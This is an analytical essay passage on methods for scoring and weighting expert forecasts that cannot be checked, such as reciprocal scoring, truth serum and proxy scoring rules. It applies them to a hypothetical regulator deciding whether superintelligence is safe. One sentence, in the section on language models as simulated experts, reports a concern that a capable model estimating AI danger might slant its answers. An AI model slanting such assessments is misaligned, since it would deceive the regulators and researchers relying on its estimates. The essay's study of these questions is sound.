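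Both versions assume that experts can tell which of their colleagues judge uncertainty well, and the evidence for this is poor. Highly rated experts tended to do worse in a few panels, and Mark Burgman and colleagues reported in 2011 that experts largely agreed about which of their peers would do well on a set of questions, but that these rankings poorly predicted who did. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found the more prominent ones less accurate.

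A likely reason is that colleagues see one another's publications and confident talks, but seldom learn whether someone's 90% ranges contain the truth nine times in ten. Still, the negative relationship comes from too few panels to justify using the ratings in reverse.

On a divided panel, ratings would also mostly reflect who had been invited. Suppose seven of ten experts think superintelligence would be safe and three think it would not. If each expert gives 80 points to their own side and 20 to the other, the larger side gets 7 × 80 + 3 × 20 = 620 of the 1,000 points, or 62% of the weight, compared with 70% under equal weights.

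### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) adapts an idea from John Maynard Keynes to reward forecasts that nobody can check. Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible contestant therefore ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will pick.

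In *reciprocal scoring*, the organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. They might ask how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other team's median answer, so the organisers can pay her within days. If she expects the other team to be careful and accurate, her best guess at its median is also her best guess at the truth.

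The formal version gives each forecaster this payoff:

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the truth, f̄ is the average forecast of the others, and C(e) is what the effort e costs her. The number α measures how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects the others to report:

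f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(f̄)] / (α + π)

If each person's evidence is an independent, unbiased estimate of the truth, the two expectations are equal and the expert reports what she believes. A bigger prize then makes people work harder, which gives them better evidence.

The scheme can also reward forecasters who do no work. If three forecasters win only when their answers match, they could all say that pandemics will kill nobody, and none of them would gain by changing her answer alone. To rule this out, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects the others who do so to reach the same answer. The last assumption is reasonable for next month's oil price but hard to accept for superintelligence, since the concerned and sceptical groups who spent eight weeks on AI risk in 2023 ended with estimates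 of 20% and 0.12%.

Private information is another problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language may leave it out of her answer because the other team won't have seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this helps only if the people who find the article are convinced by it.

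In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including share prices, temperatures and Covid cases. They randomly split the participants into three groups. They told the first that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the actual outcomes, the second that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that winners would be drawn by lot. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the first two groups' best guesses, and both groups beat the third. On the full ranges, the first group did slightly better than the second.

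For questions less than four weeks ahead, paying people to match good forecasters' predictions works about as well as paying them for being right. The superforecasters' best guesses on these questions were more accurate than those of any other group. Nobody has a comparable record on superintelligence, so there are no proven forecasters for others to match.

The experiment also tested an incentive, but a regulator with a panel of experts needs weights. If the analyst gives the most weight to the people whose answers were closest to the other team's median, the weighted answer will be close to that median, which the regulator could have used without scoring anyone.

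### Good predictors of others in the 2022 tournament

The organisers of the 2022 tournament on threats to human survival used reciprocal scoring for the questions about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that, for the extinction estimates, the organisers largely had to trust people with good records to be honest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted the other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute said it was still testing whether this skill is an early sign of who makes reliable long-range forecasts. The same pattern could easily appear if the risks were high, so it does not establish that they are probably low.

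The scoring rule may explain part of the pattern. Suppose the participants' median is 1%, the organisers score predictions of it by squared error, and two people each assume that everyone shares their own estimate. One believes the risk is 0.1% and misses the median by 0.9 percentage points. The other believes it is 20% and misses by 19 points, so her squared error is about 450 times larger, though neither understands the group particularly well. A guess that is too low can miss a median of 1% by at most one point. Scoring by ratios would make the two errors more alike, at factors of 10 and 20.

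The group's make-up also matters. Slightly more than half of the participants were superforecasters, who mostly gave low estimates, so a worried participant had to predict people unlike herself more often than an unworried one did. If the organisers had recruited mainly people who thought the risk was 30%, the best predictors of the group would probably have been people with high estimates.

Participants with lower risk estimates have tended to be better at judging what the other participants think, but accuracy in predicting events has so far had almost no correlation with risk estimates.

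### Answers that are more popular than expected

The psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed a different method, *Bayesian truth serum*, in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who enjoys opera will usually expect more opera lovers in the group than someone who hates it. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people share her taste, so her true answer seems to her the most likely to be surprisingly common.

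Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the idea to find correct answers, in a paper published in 2017. Their *surprisingly popular* rule picks the answer that beats its predicted share, even if most people chose another one. A favourite example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong. With invented numbers, the result might be:

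| | People who say yes | People who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of the group | 60% | 40% |
| Share they expect to say yes | 90% | 70% |
| Share they expect to say no | 10% | 30% |

On average, the group expects 82% to say yes (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70) and 18% to say no. Only 60% say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

Prelec's score for an individual has two parts. The first is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual share of people who gave the individual's answer and the geometric mean of the predicted shares. It is about 0.95 for people who say no and −0.30 for people who say yes. The second part penalises inaccurate predictions of how the group will answer, and it is about −0.02 for people who say no and −0.31 for people who say yes. An analyst who turned these scores into weights would favour the people who knew the answer.

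The method assumes that respondents start from the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. When this is false, the rule can pick a false answer. Suppose 10% of a group think the moon landings were faked and expect 15% to agree with them, while the other 90% expect 5% to think so. The average prediction is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%. The actual share is 10%, so the rule picks "faked" as the surprisingly popular answer.

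The rule treats a minority that believes it has seen through a popular error the same way whether that minority is right or wrong. Both sides of the argument about superintelligence include people who see themselves this way, and the rule would pick whichever side had more support than the experts predicted. If the experts had all read the latest surveys and predicted the split correctly, neither side would have more support than predicted, and the rule could not choose between them.

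Several experiments suggest that such scoring makes people more honest, including one cited by Karger and colleagues that tested truth serum in large online surveys. They also describe *choice-matching*, a simpler scheme in which a respondent's score depends on how well the people who chose the same answer predicted the whole group's answers. But a regulator's main worry about a panel on superintelligence is probably that honest experts are wrong.

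### Stand-ins for the missing outcome

Another approach keeps an ordinary scoring rule and replaces the unknown outcome with an estimate of it. Jens Witkowski, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues called these *proxy scoring rules* in 2017. The proxy might be the average of the other forecasters' answers, adjusted by the analyst. If a forecaster says p and the proxy is z, her average penalty under the quadratic rule is:

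average of (p − z)² = (p − average of z)² + variance of z

The proxy's variance doesn't depend on the expert's answer, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the proxy's average. If the proxy is noisy but right on average, that average is the true probability, and she does best by answering honestly. But if the real risk is 10% and the proxy is the other experts' average answer of 2%, her penalty is smallest if she answers 2%.

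*Surrogate scoring rules*, which Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen proposed in 2020, score forecasters against a proxy for the true outcome and correct for the proxy's known error rates. Suppose the proxy is a majority vote on whether an event happened, and the vote is "no" in 20% of cases where it did and "yes" in 10% of cases where it didn't. If the outcome were known, a forecaster who said 70% would have a quadratic penalty of 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. The analyst instead gives her a penalty of −0.024 after a "yes" vote and 0.547 after a "no" vote. If the event happened, her average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547, or 0.09, the same as if the outcome were known. If it didn't happen, her average penalty is likewise 0.49.

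The analyst estimates the two error rates from how often forecasters agree across many similar questions, assuming that their mistakes are independent given the true answer. Two experts who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. But if they read the same papers and make mostly the same mistakes, they might agree on 95%. An analyst who assumed independence would then conclude that both are right about 97% of the time.

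Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen applied the idea to betting markets in 2023. In their *self-resolving market*, traders forecast one at a time and can see all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability, so no trader knows whether she will be the last. The final forecast then serves as the answer. If the last trader says 4%, someone who said 5% earlier scores −0.17 and someone who said 20% scores −0.28. The last few traders get a fixed payment, because too few people came after them for a fair comparison.

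The researchers prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by misreporting if she expects everyone else to be honest. They reason that the last trader is a reasonable substitute for the truth because she has seen every earlier forecast and so has the most information. This is plausible when each trader holds a different piece of the relevant information. In a market on superintelligence, the last trader would have read every earlier opinion but, like the first, would never have observed a superintelligent system.

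### A mistake that everyone shares

All these methods take their standard from the group, so they can't detect a mistake that the whole group makes. For example, the formal model of reciprocal scoring assumes that the forecasters' evidence is centred on the truth. If a misleading dataset or a popular theory shifts everyone's evidence by the same amount b, and nobody notices, the forecasters behave as before. Neither more forecasters nor larger prizes would reduce b. Every forecaster would still get a good score, and the close agreement between the teams would look like success.

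Karger and colleagues' second study is a mild case of this problem. In August 2020 two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, and how much each of 13 policies would reduce the number if the government introduced it immediately. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported the teams' view that bans on gatherings of more than 50 people would do little, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

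The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. The actual figure was within their ranges, and other projections at the time were similar to theirs. But a forecaster who had foreseen the true number would have had a financial reason to report a lower one. If she expected 380,000, knew that the others expected 280,000, and cared four times as much about the prize as about being right, her best answer would have been (380,000 + 4 × 280,000) / 5 = 300,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though by only about 15% on average.

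Truth serum is better in this respect because it can reward a minority. It still needs someone on the panel to give the right answer.

Seed questions have an advantage over reciprocal scoring because they can expose errors that most forecasters share. In 2022, nearly all the forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores, and the outcomes exposed the error, although they could not show who would be right about extinction. Reciprocal scoring would have given high marks to forecasters who made the same underestimate as the others.

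The method's proponents accept much of this. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call such measures "silver-standard" and warn that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth". They recommend pairing each checkable forecast with a prediction of the other team's forecast. Over several years, organisers could see whether people who predict the other team well also forecast events accurately, and how quickly that relationship weakens for more distant events. Such a test could justify using the scores for questions that resemble the checkable ones, but the problem of transfer to superintelligence would remain.

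### Questions that the panel will settle by vote

A panel can also agree to supply the answer itself later. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel did this in 2025 with three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. No statistic could show which description was closest to what happened, so the institute asked members what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. It can then hold that vote and score the predictions against the result.

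The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025 readers pointed out that the experts had been asked to predict the share of votes rapid progress would get, not its probability. Predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving her a 55% chance of winning.

A panel member's own probability for an outcome can be far from her best prediction of the share of the panel that will vote for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36%, which is her best answer because the institute scores by squared error. Under the same scoring, a member with the same view of the panel whose best answer was 23% would believe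 that the chance of rapid progress was only about 4%. If the institute scored by the absolute size of the error, the first member's best answer would be 20%.

It is also unclear whether respondents predicted the panel's choices or gave their own probabilities. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had given his own probability, and the instructions and scenarios ran to more than three pages. The institute corrected the white paper and its announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The error affected one of the 18 questions. One of the researchers said it had no large effect on the report's findings, and the critic who analysed it in most detail agreed that it didn't invalidate the other results.

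The institute asked about votes partly because people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed, and without a vote it could never score anyone on the question. The panel's collective view is also harder to distort than one member's. Even if a member will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of his colleagues' votes at least gives the institute something other than his fixed opinion. The critic suggested asking for both the member's own probability and a prediction of the vote, which would take little extra time and make a mix-up easier to spot.

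A later vote has a further defect when the question is the safety of superintelligence, because the panel can vote only if its members are still alive and free to do so. An expert who sees a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance that everything will go well should predict that nearly everyone who votes will say "safe". A colleague who sees no risk would make the same prediction.

### Doing without scores

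An analyst who finds none of these substitutes convincing can give every expert the same weight. On ordinary questions, equal weights usually give good calibration but somewhat less precision than performance weights. The average still depends on who is on the panel. The four invented experts who put the chance of losing control at 1%, 2%, 30% and 60% have an average estimate of about 23%. If the regulator had also invited two former students of the fourth expert, and they had also said 60%, the average would have been 35.5%.

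The other option is to publish every expert's answer without combining them. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who had run expert elicitations for decades, argued for this in 2014. He considered it reasonable to combine answers when experts share a basic picture of how something works but differ over the numbers. If their basic pictures differ, an average may describe a world that none of them believes in. He recommended running the policy analysis separately with each expert's answer to see whether the disagreement changes the conclusion.

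Pooling also hides whether a panel's uncertainty comes from experts being unsure or from experts disagreeing. With equal weights, the variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose every member of one panel expects operators to keep control for 20 years, give or take 10. On another panel, half the members are almost certain that it will be 10 years and half that it will be 30. Both pooled distributions have a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of about 10. Nobody on the first panel knows much, but half of the second panel is badly wrong, and finding out which half would be very valuable. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that members' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each account for about half of the total variation in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

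Morgan's procedure sometimes makes the argument about weights unnecessary. If the regulator would refuse permission for any system with more than a 0.1% chance of escaping control, all four of the invented experts' answers lead to a refusal, since even the lowest is ten times the limit. If the limit were 5%, two answers would lead to permission and two to refusal, and the regulator would have to examine why the experts disagree. An official who approves the system after finding the two lower answers more persuasive has still weighted the panel, because the other two experts get zero weight, and no one else can check the rule behind that choice.

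## What a weighted result can say about consensus on safety

Research on AI risk has almost no precedent for weighting experts by past accuracy. Since 2025 several teams have asked experts to estimate the probability of serious harm from AI, and nearly all weighted the experts equally.

### How recent studies treat their experts

The largest of these studies is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The worst level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous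 capabilities would cause harm at that level by late 2030, or about 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

The researchers report plain averages and did not score anyone on questions with known answers. They chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, and they accept that the probabilities may be less well calibrated as a result. They describe the averages as summaries of what experts believe, and suggest following the same experts over time to address the calibration problem.

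Other teams start from benchmark results. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from the benchmark Cybench during a two-hour workshop. For each task, the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would produce working malware with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25%. Seven experts answered everything, but the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. The remaining five experts' estimates averaged 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that had mastered Cybench.

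Much of that last range came from a split between two discussion groups. One group thought a model that could solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought it would help much less, because real attacks involve many connected problems rather than isolated puzzles. The workshop had no seed questions, and a two-hour session would hardly have had room for them. Leaving out two people still gave them zero weight, although the reason was comprehension, not accuracy.

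*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to whole cyberattacks, with estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success at each step and the damage. The experts do some simple calibration exercises, but only as training. To combine their answers, a simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random and uses all of that expert's numbers together. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so this is another form of equal weighting. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study that applied the method, relied on nine cybersecurity experts who were easy for the researchers to reach.

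The researchers did test one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This kind of test can catch a careless reviewer, but it gives little evidence of whether his own ranges would contain the truth nine times in ten. The researchers say that a lack of data on harm from AI makes the models hard to validate. They hope to register predictions for future *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. The results of those studies would make good seed questions for a panel on cyberattacks.

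A single risk model can take a panel's experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and cybersecurity well. This discourages organizers of such panels from asking extra questions.

### Language models as simulated experts

Simulated experts are much easier to test. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave language models the roles of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. They hid one AI agent's score at a time on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores. Estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points and had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores.

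The simulated experts' ranges were much worse than their best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, and Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat them as calibrated intervals. The hidden scores were much like seed questions, but the researchers used them to judge whether the method works at all. They combined the panel's answers with a plain mean, a median or Cooke's pooling with equal weights.

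Weighting the five simulated experts separately would have achieved little, because they were so similar. In a study of ransomware attacks, first answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the panelists read a summary of one another's answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

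Scoring the models instead of the roles would not have helped here either. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were almost equally accurate on the benchmark questions, so they would have received similar weights, but they disagreed about the risks. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by 5 points on average and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, mostly because Opus 4.1 gave higher numbers. The two models' medians for how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level by 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

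Some errors also come from the wording of the question. In the ransomware study, four of the five simulated experts on each panel confused the average ransom among victims who pay with the average among all victims. The researchers found the mistake by reading the recorded reasoning, rewrote the question and ran it again. A calibration score would have counted the mistake as poor judgment.

Another study does weight its simulated experts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel whose final forecast gives more weight to "stable and credible contributions", and compares the panel's forecasts with those of the crowd on Metaculus. A panelist can be stable without being accurate, for example by repeating the same wrong number in every round. Agreement with the crowd doesn't establish accuracy either, because the crowd's forecast is also an opinion until the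 event happens.

Jackson and colleagues reviewed research of this kind in the paper on their workshop. They found that language models can give coherent and plausible estimates of cyber risk, but wrote that "calibration against ground truth remains a key unresolved challenge". Human experts disagree so much on these subjects that even their answers are an uncertain benchmark. Jackson and colleagues also raise a problem of circularity, because a language model that estimates the danger of advanced AI uses the same kind of technology as the system it is assessing, and a more capable model might recognise the situation and slant its answers.

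### Agreement on a method and agreement on an answer

Cooke's "rational consensus" means agreeing in advance on a method, while the "broad scientific consensus" in the *Statement on Superintelligence* presumably means agreeing on the answer.

Cooke sets four conditions for the method. Outsiders must be able to inspect the data and reproduce the calculation. The analyst must check the experts' estimates against measurements. The rules should encourage experts to say what they think, and the analyst should not judge the experts before seeing how they perform.

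A panel on superintelligence could easily meet the first and last conditions. But it could check the experts' estimates and reward honesty only on the seed questions, so an expert who thinks present AI is a poor guide to superintelligence would have a good reason to reject the procedure. The participants might also guess beforehand whom the questions would favour. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results that later occurred, so a sceptic could expect a test on similar questions to reduce his influence. The two sides would then argue about the seed questions before they discussed the risk.

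Even if ten people did accept the procedure, they couldn't commit the thousands of scientists who were not in the room.

A survey could measure whether scientists agree on the answer. Saeri and colleagues counted responses on a five-point scale as a consensus if at least 90% were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Suppose 100 scientists rate their agreement with the claim that a proposed system is safe and controllable. If 65 choose 4, 20 choose 5, seven choose 3 and eight choose 1 or 2, the responses count as a consensus, because the median is 4, 92 responses are within one point of it and 65 are exactly on it.

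A survey like this might need weights that correct for who took part. About 79% of the 272 experts came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Giving more weight to under-represented groups would bring the result closer to the opinion of the whole field. Performance weights would usually move it further away, because the field's opinion includes the opinions of its badly calibrated members.

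The researchers applied their consensus rule to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it, but not to the probabilities of catastrophe, because such rules don't suit answers that spread 100 points over several outcomes. The experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe, and they disagreed more on risks without historical frequencies, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals. The safety of superintelligence is much more like those risks than like cybercrime.

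### How few people a weighted result can represent

Performance weights often concentrate on one or two people. A simple measure is the *effective number of experts*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights:

effective number of experts = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The effective number of experts is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For ten experts with equal weights, it is 10. In the invented example, where expert A has 96% of the weight and expert B has 4%, it is 1.08, so the pooled figure is mainly A's opinion. In the Great Lakes study, only two of the nine experts had any weight, so the effective number could not be higher than 2.

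Suppose that eight of ten experts put the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system at 20%, and the other two put it at 0.5%. If one of those two has the best score on the seed questions and gets all the weight, the panel's result is 0.5%, compared with 16.1% under equal weights. If skill on the seed questions carries over to this question, 0.5% could be the better estimate. But it would be wrong to call it the panel's consensus when eight of the ten members put the risk 40 times higher.

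A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest answers. If every expert gave an answer between 0.1% and 0.3%, no choice of weights could move the result outside that range. Weights make a large difference only when experts disagree a lot, so a result that depends heavily on the weights is evidence that the panel has not reached a consensus in the ordinary sense.

### How much the weights decide

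The tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts, show the size of the effect. If the superforecasters get a share w of the weight and the AI experts get the rest, the pooled estimate in per cent is:

0.38 × w + 3 × (1 − w) = 3 − 2.62 × w

| Superforecasters' share | AI experts' share | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.64% |
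| 50% | 50% | 1.69% |
| 10% | 90% | 2.74% |

The highest figure in the table is more than four times the lowest, although nobody has changed their mind about anything. If a regulator refused to accept a risk above 1%, the pooled estimate would pass only if the superforecasters had at least 76% of the weight. With a limit of 2%, they would need 38%. (These are estimates of extinction from any cause involving AI, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe any particular system.)

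A difference of two seed questions can produce a split of about 90 to 10 in the weights. Suppose each group counts as a single expert who answers ten seed questions, and the two have equal information scores. One group has one true answer below its 90% ranges and one above, and the other has two on each side. Each group's remaining true answers split evenly around its medians. The calibration scores are then 0.83 and 0.10, which give weights of about 89% and 11%. The pooled estimate would be 0.67% if the superforecasters had the better score and 2.71% if the AI experts did, so the two questions would have decided which side of the 1% limit it fell on.

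The result also depends on the pooling rule. The classical model averages the probabilities, which gives 1.69% at equal weights. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 1.07% from the same two probabilities. Switching rules can change the result by more than a third even when the weights stay the same.

### Using the figure to lift a ban

Suppose a government has banned superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and a panel's performance-weighted estimate of the risk falls below the legal limit. One view is that the government should not use the figure, because weights that nobody has validated for this question would lead people to trust it more than they should. A minister could truthfully announce that "a panel weighted for accuracy" had put the risk at 0.64%. Most listeners would assume that the experts were weighted by their accuracy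 on safety questions, when the seed questions might have been about benchmark scores.

Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current risk models probably work as lower bounds, because each one covers only some of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound is useful for comparing precautions, but an official deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound, because a low estimate might mean that the analysts left out the scenario that mattered. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a very detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when its data are poor.

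The opposing view is that every panel already weights people and should do so openly. Saeri's team invited 826 experts through the two recruitment channels where it could track responses, and 163 completed the survey. Anyone who was not invited and did not find the study another way had a weight of zero. The experts also chose which risks to rate, so each estimate came from between 34 and 163 people. If the weighting formula is published before the experts answer, the losing side can at least see why it lost, and outsiders can recalculate the result with other weights.

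This second argument is a good reason to publish the weights, but it doesn't show that they should come from seed questions about present AI, since an analyst could publish equal weights just as openly. The case for performance weights still depends on whether accuracy on those seed questions carries over to questions about the safety of superintelligence.

A regulator could use the performance-weighted estimate alongside the equal-weighted estimate and each group's own estimate, and commit in advance to lifting the ban only if every estimate is below the limit. With the tournament's numbers and a limit of 1%, the ban would stay, because the AI experts' estimate is 3%. Agreement among the estimates would still not prove safety, because two independent methods can agree and both be wrong, as Murray and colleagues point out about their own checks.

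A rule like this gives any pessimistic group a veto as long as it stays pessimistic. Supporters of the ban would probably accept that, since it is close to what they mean by consensus. Developers would object that a few people could block the technology forever. If only the weighted figure had to fall below the limit, the decision would depend on the choice of weights.

### Reporting what the experts do not know

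A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has proposed reporting two numbers instead, called *belief* and *plausibility*.

These terms come from a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. An expert distributes 100% among the possible outcomes, but she may leave some of it uncommitted. Her belief in an outcome is the share that her evidence directly supports. Its plausibility is everything except the share that supports the opposite:

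plausibility of losing control = 1 − belief in keeping control

Suppose an expert has evidence worth 5% for losing control and 60% for keeping it, and leaves 35% uncommitted. Her belief in losing control is 5%, and its plausibility, which includes the uncommitted 35%, is 40%. To give a single probability, she would have to divide the 35% between the two outcomes without evidence for how to split it. For the coin, the first person's belief and plausibility are both close to 50%, while the second person's are 0% and 100%.

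The theory also lets the analyst express doubts about transfer by *discounting* an expert, which means multiplying her committed shares by a reliability between 0 and 1 and moving the rest to the uncommitted part. If both groups in the tournament had a reliability of 0.5, an invented figure, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become a belief of 0.19% and a plausibility of 50.19%. The AI experts' 3% would become 1.5% and 51.5%. With equal weights, the averages would be about 0.8% and 51%, and the difference between the groups would be small compared with the 50% that each leaves uncommitted.

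Performance weights always add up to 100%, so they can't reduce every expert's influence at once, as discounting can. But discounting requires someone to choose how reliable the experts are, and for superintelligence there is nothing to estimate that from.

Dempster's rule, the best-known way to combine several experts' evidence in this theory, can also go badly wrong when the experts disagree. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example that a panel on superintelligence could easily reproduce. One expert gives 99% to a safe outcome and 1% to a limited accident, and another gives 99% to a catastrophe and 1% to a limited accident. Dempster's rule keeps only the outcomes that both experts consider possible, so it gives a limited accident 100%, although both thought it very unlikely. Averaging the two experts' percentages avoids this. Murray and colleagues also note that methods of this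 kind represent uncertainty cleanly but can require a lot of computation, which is a further difficulty for large models.

With a range from 0.8% to 51%, a regulator would have to decide who bears the burden of proof before deciding whether to lift the ban. If the law required the plausibility of losing control to be below 1% before the ban could be lifted, the ban would stay in place until developers produced evidence of safety. If the ban could continue only while the belief was above 1%, it would end for lack of evidence unless critics produced evidence of danger.
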